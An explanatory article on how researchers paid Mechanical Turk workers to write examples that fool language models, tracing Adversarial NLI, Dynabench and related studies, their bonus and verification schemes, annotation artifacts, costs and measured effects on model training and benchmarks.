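# Adversarial Data Collection on Amazon Mechanical Turk: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

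## Why were Mechanical Turk workers asked to fool language models?

In adversarial data collection, people build datasets for training and testing AI models by writing examples, seeing how a model answers them, and looking for ones that the model gets wrong but another person would get right. Starting in 2019, researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to do this with language models, which are programs that learn to process text from large collections of it. The best-known results are the dataset presented in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) and the web platform presented in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021).

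Researchers created Adversarial NLI and Dynabench because they had lost confidence in benchmarks, the shared tests they use to compare models. New benchmarks stopped being useful within a year or two, and models could score well on them without doing the intended task.

### Natural language inference

Much of the work concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a text, called the context, makes a second sentence, called the hypothesis, definitely true, definitely false, or neither. Suppose the context reads "Maria slept through the whole train ride to Leeds." The hypothesis "Maria travelled by rail" is an entailment, because the context makes it definitely true. "Maria spent the ride reading a novel" is a contradiction, because she was asleep. "Maria was on her way to visit her brother" is neutral, because the context doesn't settle whether it is true.

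*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) points out that many more complex tasks, such as question answering and summarization, reduce to NLI. For instance, a summary is faithful if the original article entails every sentence in it. NLI also needed a lot of data. The two standard datasets of the period, SNLI and MultiNLI, together supplied about 943,000 training examples. Research groups could not write that many sentences themselves, so they paid crowdworkers to write them.

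### How a researcher used Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk opened in late 2005 and closed in September 2026. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform full time, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up, and describes the work as typically underpaid. A researcher joined as a "requester", divided the job into Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs), set a price for each and posted them. In one HIT, a worker might read a photo caption and write three sentences about it.

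By default, any active worker could take any HIT, according to Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*. Requesters limited who could take a HIT with qualifications, which are attributes attached to a worker's account. They could require a minimum approval rating, which is 95% in Amazon's example. They could also test workers on HITs with known answers and admit only those whose scores reached a threshold, which is 80% in Amazon's tutorial on accuracy requirements.

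Workers were paid only after the requester approved their work, which could take up to 30 days under Amazon's rules. If the requester rejected a HIT, the worker was not paid for it and their approval rating fell, which reduced their access to later HITs. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject work only when a worker was clearly making no effort, and noted that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". According to Amazon's *SendBonus*, requesters could also pay a bonus on top of the HIT's price, with a message giving the reason and a fee to Amazon.

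These rules affected the sentences researchers got. At a fixed price per HIT, a worker earns more per hour by working faster, and a correct but formulaic sentence pays the same as an inventive one. The bonus let researchers pay for something other than the number of HITs completed.

### Benchmarks that wore out

A benchmark saturates when the best models reach the top of its scale, so that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Benchmarks used to take many years to saturate. According to Nie and colleagues, models took around 15 years to come close to human performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about seven to surpass it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2018, the creators of GLUE, a benchmark that combined several language tasks, judged that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". Google's language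 model BERT appeared the same year, and Kiela and colleagues report that GLUE saturated within a year. By 2021 models had also passed the human score on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement.

The models that quickly saturated these benchmarks still failed simple examples that researchers devised to probe them. Fast saturation can mean that models have become very good, but here something in the benchmarks was making the task easier than it looked.

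### How writing habits gave away the answers

In NLI, researchers showed that a model could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. To build SNLI, crowdworkers read a context taken from an image caption and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. Without the context the task should be impossible, because nobody can say whether "Maria travelled by rail" follows from a text they have not read. But the classifier scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label, even though it treated each sentence as little more than a bag of words and word pairs.

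When Nie and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, the score was higher. RoBERTa got about 71% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, against 33% for chance. It got about 93% when it was also given the context, so most of its improvement over chance didn't require comparing the two texts.

The explanation is how people write when they have to produce many sentences quickly. The SNLI instructions gave an example about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets on a couch. Workers seem to have copied these patterns and added their own. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word in the caption with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose,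 a cause or an adjective that the caption did not mention. For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "never", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats appear often in contradictions, probably because so many of the captions describe dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artifacts. They measured them with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

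PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

A value of zero means that the word carries no information about the label, and a high positive value means that the word strongly indicates the label. Even the most informative words were fairly rare, so no single word accounted for most of the problem, but the clues had a combined effect. Sentence length was another clue. Half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Every word of the hypothesis appeared in the context in 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% for the other labels, which suggests that workers wrote these entailments by deleting words from the context.

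An example can fit this pattern and still be correct, as "There are animals outdoors" does follow from a text about dogs in a field. The problem is that, across the dataset, certain words appear more often with certain labels, so a model can learn these associations and get most of the score without reasoning.

To measure how far the leading models depended on this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap may exaggerate the dependence, because sentences that can't be classified by counting words may also be harder to reason about. Since 72.7% is still more than double chance, these models had learned some inference, but how much can't be determined from the overall score of 86.5%.

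Other datasets had the same pattern as SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. Out-of-domain testing, the usual safeguard, didn't catch the problem either. It uses data from a different source than the training data, or data collected in a different way, and is meant to show whether a model has learned the task or only the quirks of one dataset. In MultiNLI's out-of-domain test, the "mismatched" set, the contexts come from genres absent from the training data. The hypothesis-only classifier still scored 52.3% on it, only slightly below its 53.9% on familiar genres. Workers had the same writing task for the new genres, so their habits carried over.

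### Filtering, perturbing and writing anew

Gururangan and colleagues explain why deleting examples whose wording gives away the label works poorly. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which is a new artifact. Deletion also removes examples that teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested intervening while workers are still writing, perhaps with a system that flags overused tricks. Adversarial data collection is similar, but it uses a full model instead of the flagging system and pays workers for fooling it.

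Readers can easily confuse adversarial data collection with two other techniques that are also called "adversarial". In adversarial filtering, software such as AFLite (2020) runs models over a pool of existing examples and discards those that are too easy to predict. In automatic perturbation, software alters the inputs of an existing test, for instance by adding a sentence to a passage or changing a single character, and records whether the model's answer becomes wrong.

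Filtering only selects from existing examples, so it cannot expose a weakness that none of them tests. Perturbation can, but only through the kinds of edit that a programmer has thought of or an algorithm can find, and the correct answer must still be known after the edit. A person writing from scratch can use idiom, arithmetic, wordplay or general knowledge. But people also cost money and make mistakes about the correct label, so the method's success depends on how researchers pay them and check their work.

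### Earlier contests between people and models

Researchers had been working on those two problems since at least 2011, when Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to fool two classifiers. The classifiers screened web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and the other for adult content. The workers searched the web for existing pages that the classifier would get wrong, and did not write any text themselves.

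Workers were asked to fool language models because some errors are hard to find by random sampling. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and a classifier is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 20,000 pages has about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier misses one of them. A reviewer would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and would also come across about 1,000 false alarms. Checking only the pages on which the classifier is unsure takes less work, but it misses the most dangerous errors, where the classifier is confident and wrong.

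Attenberg and colleagues tied workers' pay to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each error they found, with the full amount paid only when the classifier was almost certain of its wrong answer. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for a human verdict and could not tell whether they were doing well, so the designers began showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then went after easy errors, harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, and some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The designers fixed much of this by creating separate tasks for missed hate speech and for false alarms, and by having trusted judges from outside Mechanical Turk decide which submissions counted as errors.

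In the final version, 27% of the hate-speech submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of the pages in a sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors that workers found. These percentages measure how productive the search was, not how often the classifiers failed on ordinary pages. Attenberg and colleagues left open whether retraining on the errors would help, and warned that training a model on too many of its worst mistakes can ruin it.

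Two projects from 2017 applied the contest to language tasks, and Nie and colleagues name both as inspirations. *Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Mechanical Turker Descent, a game in which each worker taught a virtual dragon to follow written commands such as "kill the orc". Thirty workers played in each of five rounds. A worker had to supply ten valid examples to earn the base pay, and the interface showed whether the current model already handled each one. The dragons then competed on examples the other players had written. First place earned a $13 bonus, the next three places $8, the next four $3, and ninth to nineteenth place $1.

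Workers in this competition were only partly trying to fool the model. Easy examples gave points to rivals, but impossibly hard ones taught the worker's own dragon nothing, so the best strategy was to write examples slightly harder than it could already handle. For the same total spending, the competition produced a model with 41.8% accuracy, against 33.4% when workers got a fixed payment per example. Most of that gain seems to have come from the contest and its prizes. When Yang and colleagues fixed the number of examples at ten per worker, the competition reached 38.6% without feedback from the model and 40.2% with it, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs. One worker in the early trials wrote on a forum that players had "zero reason to put any effort into the non bonus versions".

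The other project, Build It Break It, was a competition between researchers, described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017). "Builders" submitted systems for a language task, mainly judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. "Breakers" studied the systems' answers on sample data, then made slight changes to existing sentences. A breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping that a system would read "mad" as a complaint. The original and changed sentences formed a pair, which broke a system if it got one right and the other wrong.

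The teams competed for a place in the ranking. For each system, the organizers multiplied its ordinary accuracy by the share of a team's pairs that broke it, then averaged the results, so breaking a more accurate system counted for more. The teams from Utrecht and Ohio State, which chose their edits on linguistic grounds, scored 31.2 and 28.7. Two teams that generated edits with software scored 19.3 and 7.5. Four teams are too few to establish whether people are better than programs at breaking systems, but the result was consistent with the hope that they are.

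The breakers also labeled their own sentences, and Ettinger and colleagues found some of those labels questionable. A breaker who mislabels a sentence can get credit for "breaking" a system that answered correctly. The researchers recommended that outsiders, such as crowdworkers, check the labels in future competitions, at least where someone disputes them.

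## How did Adversarial NLI and Dynabench collect their data?

Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI in three rounds. In each round, workers on Mechanical Turk wrote hypotheses to fool a target model, and the researchers then trained a stronger target model on the results for the next round. Researchers call this repeated process dynamic adversarial data collection. Dynabench later turned it into a public website that other research groups could use for their own tasks.

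### One hypothesis from start to finish

Each worker received a context and a target label. In one case from round 1, the context was a short Wikipedia passage about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, which mentioned his assassination. The target label was entailment, which the instructions worded as "definitely correct". The worker needed a hypothesis that was true given the passage but that the model would label differently, and wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia."

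The screen then showed the model's probability for each label. The model predicted neutral, so the attempt apparently succeeded. If it had predicted entailment, the worker would have tried again with the same context and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. Workers who fooled the model also explained why they thought it had failed. This worker pointed out that an assassination requires another person, and guessed that the model did not recognize the phrase "laid waste".

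Two other workers, the verifiers, then checked the label, and both chose entailment. When the two disagreed, a third decided. In round 2, for example, a worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" to contradict a passage contrasting melee weapons with ranged ones. One verifier agreed with the writer's label, another chose neutral, and the third sided with the writer. Verifiers could also overrule a writer by agreeing on a different label. Nie and colleagues discarded examples on which the verifiers reached no agreement.

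The sentence about the editor is a valid entailment, but its English is odd because "lay waste to" usually describes destroying places, such as towns and farmland, and rarely describes harming a journalist. The worker probably would not have written it if they had not been trying to fool a model.

### What the bonus prevented

Workers earned a standard rate, plus a bonus if a hypothesis fooled the model and the verifiers confirmed its label. Nie and colleagues raised the payments as the rounds got harder.

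Workers earned the bonus only if they fooled the model and the verifiers approved their example. Without the verifiers, a worker assigned entailment could have written an obvious contradiction, and the software would have recorded an error when the model correctly labeled it a contradiction. Some workers in *Beat the Machine* had tried a version of this. Workers could have used the quick formulas common in SNLI if they had needed only the verifiers' approval. Assigning the label in advance also stopped workers from repeatedly choosing whichever label was hardest for the model.

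### Three rounds against stronger models

The first target model was BERT. For rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points, and the software picked one at random for each attempt so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. They also added FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to the training data. In round 3, they widened the range of contexts to test whether the models could handle unfamiliar kinds of text.

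| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa (several copies) | RoBERTa (several copies) |
| Data used to train it | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides |
| Training examples collected | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
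| Average tries per context | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per verified error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |
| Apparent model error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |

The apparent error rate is the share of all submitted hypotheses, including failed attempts, on which the model disagreed with the writer. The verified error rate is the share on which the model disagreed and other people confirmed the writer's label.

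In round 1, other people confirmed the labels of 62% of the hypotheses that seemed to fool the model (18.33 divided by 29.68). In round 2, they confirmed only 49%. The rate fell because confirmed errors dropped by more than half, while apparent successes that failed the check dropped only from about 11% of all submissions to about 9%, so the workers had not become more careless. Verification therefore becomes more important as models improve. Without it, about half the examples in a test set built from round 2's apparent successes would have had disputed labels.

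The verified rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it kept falling, to 6.92%. To find out what was fooling the models, an expert annotator examined 500 confirmed errors from each round. In round 1, 38% involved numbers, often dates and ages, because Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates. By round 3 that share had fallen, and errors involving word meanings, such as synonyms, had become more common. Reasoning from outside knowledge was the most common type in every round, appearing in more than half of the errors.

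### Which examples people checked

The development set, which researchers use to tune models, and the test set each contain 3,200 examples, all of them verified errors. Nie and colleagues put the other examples they kept into the training set, which has 162,865. For more than four fifths of the training examples, the target model's answer matched the label the writer intended, and no verifier checked these examples.

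Cost is probably why Nie and colleagues left these examples unchecked. Two judgments on each would have meant more than 250,000 extra judgments, for examples that earned no bonus and would not affect test scores. The model's agreement with the writer is also some evidence that the label is right, though it is weak because both can make the same mistake. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that checking the training data would probably have improved it.

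Nie and colleagues took more care over the test set because they worried that models might learn the habits of particular writers. They set aside some workers as "exclusive" writers, whose examples appear in the test set but never in the training data. Models that relied on personal style should have scored much lower on these writers' examples. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on them and 53.7% on the whole test set. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible. Four points is more than negligible, but it is far too small a drop for personal style to explain most of the score.

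### How models scored in 2019

The BERT model from round 1 scores 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only examples it got wrong. The RoBERTa models from rounds 2 and 3 score about 20% on their own rounds' test sets, because each round used several copies of the model and an example that fooled one copy did not always fool the others. Scores of 20% are still well below the 33% that guessing would give, so workers had mostly found weaknesses that the copies shared.

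Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all three rounds and the older datasets, and it scored 73.8% on round 1, 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. A version given only the hypothesis scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Including the context therefore added about 24 points in round 1, but less than three in each of the other two.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the later test sets were too hard for the models of the time. They ruled out bad training data as the cause by training RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone, after which it scored about 86% on MultiNLI, as well as BERT did after training on SNLI and MultiNLI. But the hypothesis-only scores show that Adversarial NLI has annotation artifacts of its own. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI does no better than chance on Adversarial NLI, because paying workers to fool a model that had learned the old clues got rid of those clues.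 After training on Adversarial NLI, the hypothesis-only model beats chance by 8 to 18 points, depending on the round, which shows that workers left new clues.

### How models have scored since

Large language models, which can attempt a task from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, did badly on Adversarial NLI at first. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that all the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance. On round 3, the full model closed almost half of the gap between chance and the best result at the time. On round 2, it stayed close to chance, scoring between 33.9% and 35.4% according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

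By late 2024, models had improved a great deal but were still far from perfect. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Even the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), did not exceed 70% accuracy on round 3's development set, although the best models reached 80 to 90% on some other NLI datasets.

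Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) report the best scores by round in *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*. They had Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, write out its reasoning before choosing a label, then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correctly labeling round 3 training examples that a smaller model had got wrong. Its scores rose in every round, even though nobody had verified most of that training set. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) trained a far smaller model conventionally, without written reasoning, and it still beat RoBERTa in the two harder rounds.

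| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | Nie and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | Nie and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 79.8% | 70.8% | 66.1% | Miralles-González and colleagues |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% | Miralles-González and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70.4% | 57.2% | 55.3% | Boufouss and colleagues |

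Round 3 still separates models of roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) gave six open models in this range different sets of examples in the prompt. The models' best results on round 3 ranged from 50 to 67 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives the three labels equal weight. These results don't establish how the leading models of 2026 would do. Developers of large models rarely report NLI results, and Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major release that had.

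Some of the remaining errors may be due to the labels. In round 2, a worker read about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same title, and wrote "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The verifiers accepted this as an entailment, which was correct in 2019. A model that calculates the ages in 2026 gets 48 and 22, so it answers "contradiction" and is marked wrong.

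The expert who examined the development sets for Nie and colleagues flagged only 3 to 4% of examples as ambiguous or debatable. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later classified all three development sets by type of inference, but they did so to explain the models' errors, not to collect new labels. ChaosNLI, which gathered 100 human labels per example, covered SNLI, MultiNLI and a third dataset but not Adversarial NLI. Such relabeling can change how a score is interpreted. When Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI examples that the largest Llama model had supposedly got wrong, they found that all 40 left some room for interpretation.

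### What Dynabench added

Adversarial NLI was a single project with its own software. Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues launched with a fourth round of NLI collection, let anyone with a web browser try to fool a model in a similar way. A visitor picked a task, wrote an example and immediately saw the target model's answer. An "inspect model" function showed how much each word had contributed to that answer, which could help the visitor decide what to try next. Other people then verified the examples that fooled the model.

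Dynabench let researchers target any model, or several at once. The fourth NLI round used two models with different designs so that the data would depend less on one model's weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues hoped that linguists and enthusiasts would take part for the challenge and a place on the leaderboard, since fooling models was becoming too hard for casual writers. A tool called Mephisto connected paid Mechanical Turk workers to the same system.

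Dynabench opened with four tasks, and each needed a rule for deciding when a model had failed. In NLI, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, the model predicted a label, so any wrong label counted as a failure. In question answering, the worker asked a question about a Wikipedia passage and marked the answer in the text. A model's answer could be slightly longer or shorter than the worker's and still be right, so the software counted a failure only if the two answers had too few words in common.

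Kiela and colleagues report verified model error rates of 33.24% for NLI, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for sentiment and 43.90% for hate speech, and take them as evidence that language processing was "far from solved". They warn against comparing the rates across tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed.

Dynabench's 33.24% verified error rate for NLI is also hard to reconcile with Adversarial NLI, whose rate over three rounds was 9.52%. Dynabench's total of 170,294 NLI examples is only about 1,000 more than those three rounds contain. Even if every new example were a verified error, the combined rate would be about 10%. The 33.24% may describe only the fourth round, which would mean it is based on very few examples.

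### Who should write, and from what starting point

Dynabench's sentiment project tested whether workers write better examples when they have something to start from. The target model labeled sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Some workers wrote original sentences to fool it, while others received a real sentence from a product or service review and edited it until the model got it wrong. Kiela and colleagues report that the second group generally made substantial edits and produced more varied language than the first. A Stanford team used this approach in DynaSent, the dataset that came out of the project. Workers who start from nothing seem to fall back on a few ideas, as they did in SNLI, and a real review gives them topics and phrasing they would not have thought of.

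The hate speech project hired analysts instead of crowdworkers because whether a statement is hateful often depends on the speaker and the context. The organizers trained the analysts and gave them feedback throughout. The first target model was a RoBERTa model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. Over four rounds the analysts entered 41,255 examples, and the organizers retrained the model after each round.

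Using a small team again raises the risk that a model will learn the habits of a few writers. To reduce this risk, from round 2 onward the analysts edited about half of their entries just enough to turn a hateful statement into a harmless one or the reverse. The two versions share nearly all their wording, so a model can't tell them apart by the writer's style. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tested. The project had no comparison group of crowdworkers, so we don't know how much of that success came from the analysts' training.

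### What the examples cost

Writing and validating an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, according to estimates that Kiela and colleagues got from the datasets' creators. The extra money pays for failed attempts and verification, and Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool. In Adversarial NLI, workers' time per verified error had already risen from a little over three minutes in round 1 to almost six in round 2.

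Kiela and colleagues argue that the method could still be worth its cost if the resulting benchmarks last longer. Adversarial NLI has lasted much longer than GLUE. Seven years after its creation, round 3 still distinguished stronger mid-sized models from weaker ones.

### From four tasks to a general platform

At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short configuration file, from which the software generated the pages for writing and checking examples, the leaderboard and the system for running models. Researchers running a task could also have workers verify examples that had not fooled the model, which had gone unchecked in Adversarial NLI. But they had to find and pay workers themselves, or install their own copy of Dynabench and run it on Mechanical Turk.

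By April 2022 Dynabench had 24 tasks, and 5,595 crowdworkers had contributed 559,229 examples. Some newer projects did not involve fooling a model. The organizers of a machine translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used Dynabench only to run and rank the entries. DataPerf, a working group of the nonprofit MLCommons, had participants submit training data for an image-labeling task, and the platform trained models on each submission and scored them. Researchers could no longer use Mechanical Turk to pay people to fool models after the marketplace closed in September 2026.

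## Does data written to fool a model make better models and fairer tests?

Training on adversarial data makes models better at other adversarial examples, but it has often left their performance on text collected in other ways unchanged or somewhat worse. Tests built from such data are hard, but their scores are difficult to interpret because they depend on which model the workers were trying to fool.

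### Swapping ordinary data for adversarial data

More training data usually helps whatever its quality, so a fair comparison keeps the number of examples equal. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a sample of SNLI and MultiNLI, then replaced part of the sample with the same number of Adversarial NLI examples. Accuracy on the Adversarial NLI development sets rose from 45.1% to 72.6% for round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% for round 2, and from 27.1% to 42.0% for round 3. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by half a point or less.

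The round 1 gain is convincing. The gains on rounds 2 and 3 are less convincing, because a model trained on Adversarial NLI and shown only the hypothesis also scores about 42% there. RoBERTa may have improved on those rounds just by learning the new annotation artifacts.

Tests written by other researchers give better evidence of what the models learned. Nie and colleagues used "stress tests", each aimed at one weakness. When they added Adversarial NLI to RoBERTa's training data, its score on numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, and its scores on antonyms rose by four or five points. Scores on negation, word overlap and spelling errors barely changed. The comparison did not control for the amount of training data, but the largest gain was in a skill that workers had targeted heavily, since more than a third of the confirmed errors in round 1 involved numbers.

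### Stronger target models, stranger questions

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, ran a similar comparison for question answering. Mechanical Turk workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages to fool one of three models: BERT, RoBERTa, or BiDAF, which is older and weaker than BERT. The researchers then trained new copies of RoBERTa, each on 10,000 questions written to fool one of these models or on 10,000 questions about the same passages from SQuAD, a standard dataset. The scores below are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. Natural Questions is a dataset of real search queries.

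| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| Written to fool BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written to fool BiDAF helped RoBERTa with the hardest questions almost as much as training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself, so adversarial data can stay useful after its target model is obsolete. But the stronger the target model, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary SQuAD questions. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that workers facing a strong model write questions less like ordinary ones. The loss disappeared when they trained RoBERTa on the full SQuAD dataset and the adversarial questions together.

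### A randomized comparison

SQuAD's questions came from an earlier project, so some of these differences could be due to the workers or the instructions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, dealt with this by assigning workers at random. The study involved 984 Mechanical Turk workers, 741 of whom wrote questions, and cost about $50,000 over seven months. One group tried to fool BERT, another a model called ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model to fool. All three groups saw the same passages.

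Workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, which took two to three minutes. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay.

The researchers also separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, they put those two in one dataset, two chosen at random from the same five in another, and two from the standard group in a third. Each dataset had about 11,300 training questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The first two columns average Kaushik and colleagues' results over 12 out-of-domain datasets, and the last shows results on the *Beat the AI* questions written to fool RoBERTa.

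| Training questions | BERT, 12 outside datasets | RoBERTa, 12 outside datasets | RoBERTa, *Beat the AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, successful only | 23.4 | 38.0 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, chosen at random | 30.2 | 42.6 | 21.3 |
| Standard | 33.2 | 43.9 | 12.8 |

Training on adversarial data helped on adversarial tests. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on the three *Beat the AI* sets when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on standard data. On the outside datasets, standard data generally worked better. BERT did significantly better with it on 9 of the 12, often by more than ten points. One exception was DROP, whose creators had also used a target model. Adversarial training often helped there.

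Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. When questions were chosen at random instead, RoBERTa kept nearly all of its gain on the adversarial test and lost little elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that writing questions against a model may matter more than whether the questions fool it.

Wrong labels may be part of the reason, since a model can appear to be fooled when the worker's own label is wrong. Kaushik and colleagues describe a bonus that depended only on the model's answer, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. In Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues found that confirmed model errors were much more valuable for training than the same number of unverified examples.

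The bonus also changed what workers asked about. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who noticed this had a reason to stop asking for them. In development sets of equal size, 148 standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the randomly chosen adversarial questions and 50 of those that fooled the model. Questions needing numerical reasoning became more common, rising from 7 in a sample of 100 standard questions to 18 in the random adversarial sample. A few workers ignored the instructions and wrote puzzles about the passage itself, such as asking for the number one less than the largest number in it. Such a collection gives a model fewer examples of the plain questions that are common in most other datasets.

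### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round, against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when collection continues for much longer. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, from scientific, historical, biographical and narrative books, and a version of NLI with two labels, entailment and not entailment.

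Separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers wrote hypotheses with no model, against a fixed RoBERTa model, or against one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each method ran for 20 rounds of 550 hypotheses. Workers facing a model earned a bonus only if they fooled it and their label passed verification. The researchers kept a hypothesis only if all three verifiers agreed on its label or, when those three were split, if four out of five agreed.

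For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages without a model to fool. Standard data produced the most accurate models for the first four rounds, but then its benefits levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic adversarial data had 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. Training on data written against the unchanging model gave an accuracy between those two. People scored 93.2%.

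Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to the greater variety of the dynamic data. It had more distinct word pairs, longer sentences and more complex grammar, and a hypothesis-only model scored 69.7% on it, compared with 75.4% on the standard data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, but they consider the expense worthwhile because extra standard examples had stopped helping.

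The advantage was smaller for a model that workers had not been trying to fool. ALBERT, a newer model, made 16% fewer errors with the dynamic data than with the standard data (85.8% accuracy versus 83.1%). On two outside tests, MultiNLI's mismatched set and HANS, which checks whether models are misled by shared words, none of the three methods changed the model's accuracy much.

### Why both studies can be right

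Wallace and colleagues hypothesized that many rounds of adversarial data collection would overcome the limits Kaushik and colleagues found. They were right about new questions on familiar passages, but neither study found a general benefit on outside tests. Kaushik and colleagues also stopped after one round, a point at which standard data was still ahead in Wallace and colleagues' study, so the results are compatible.

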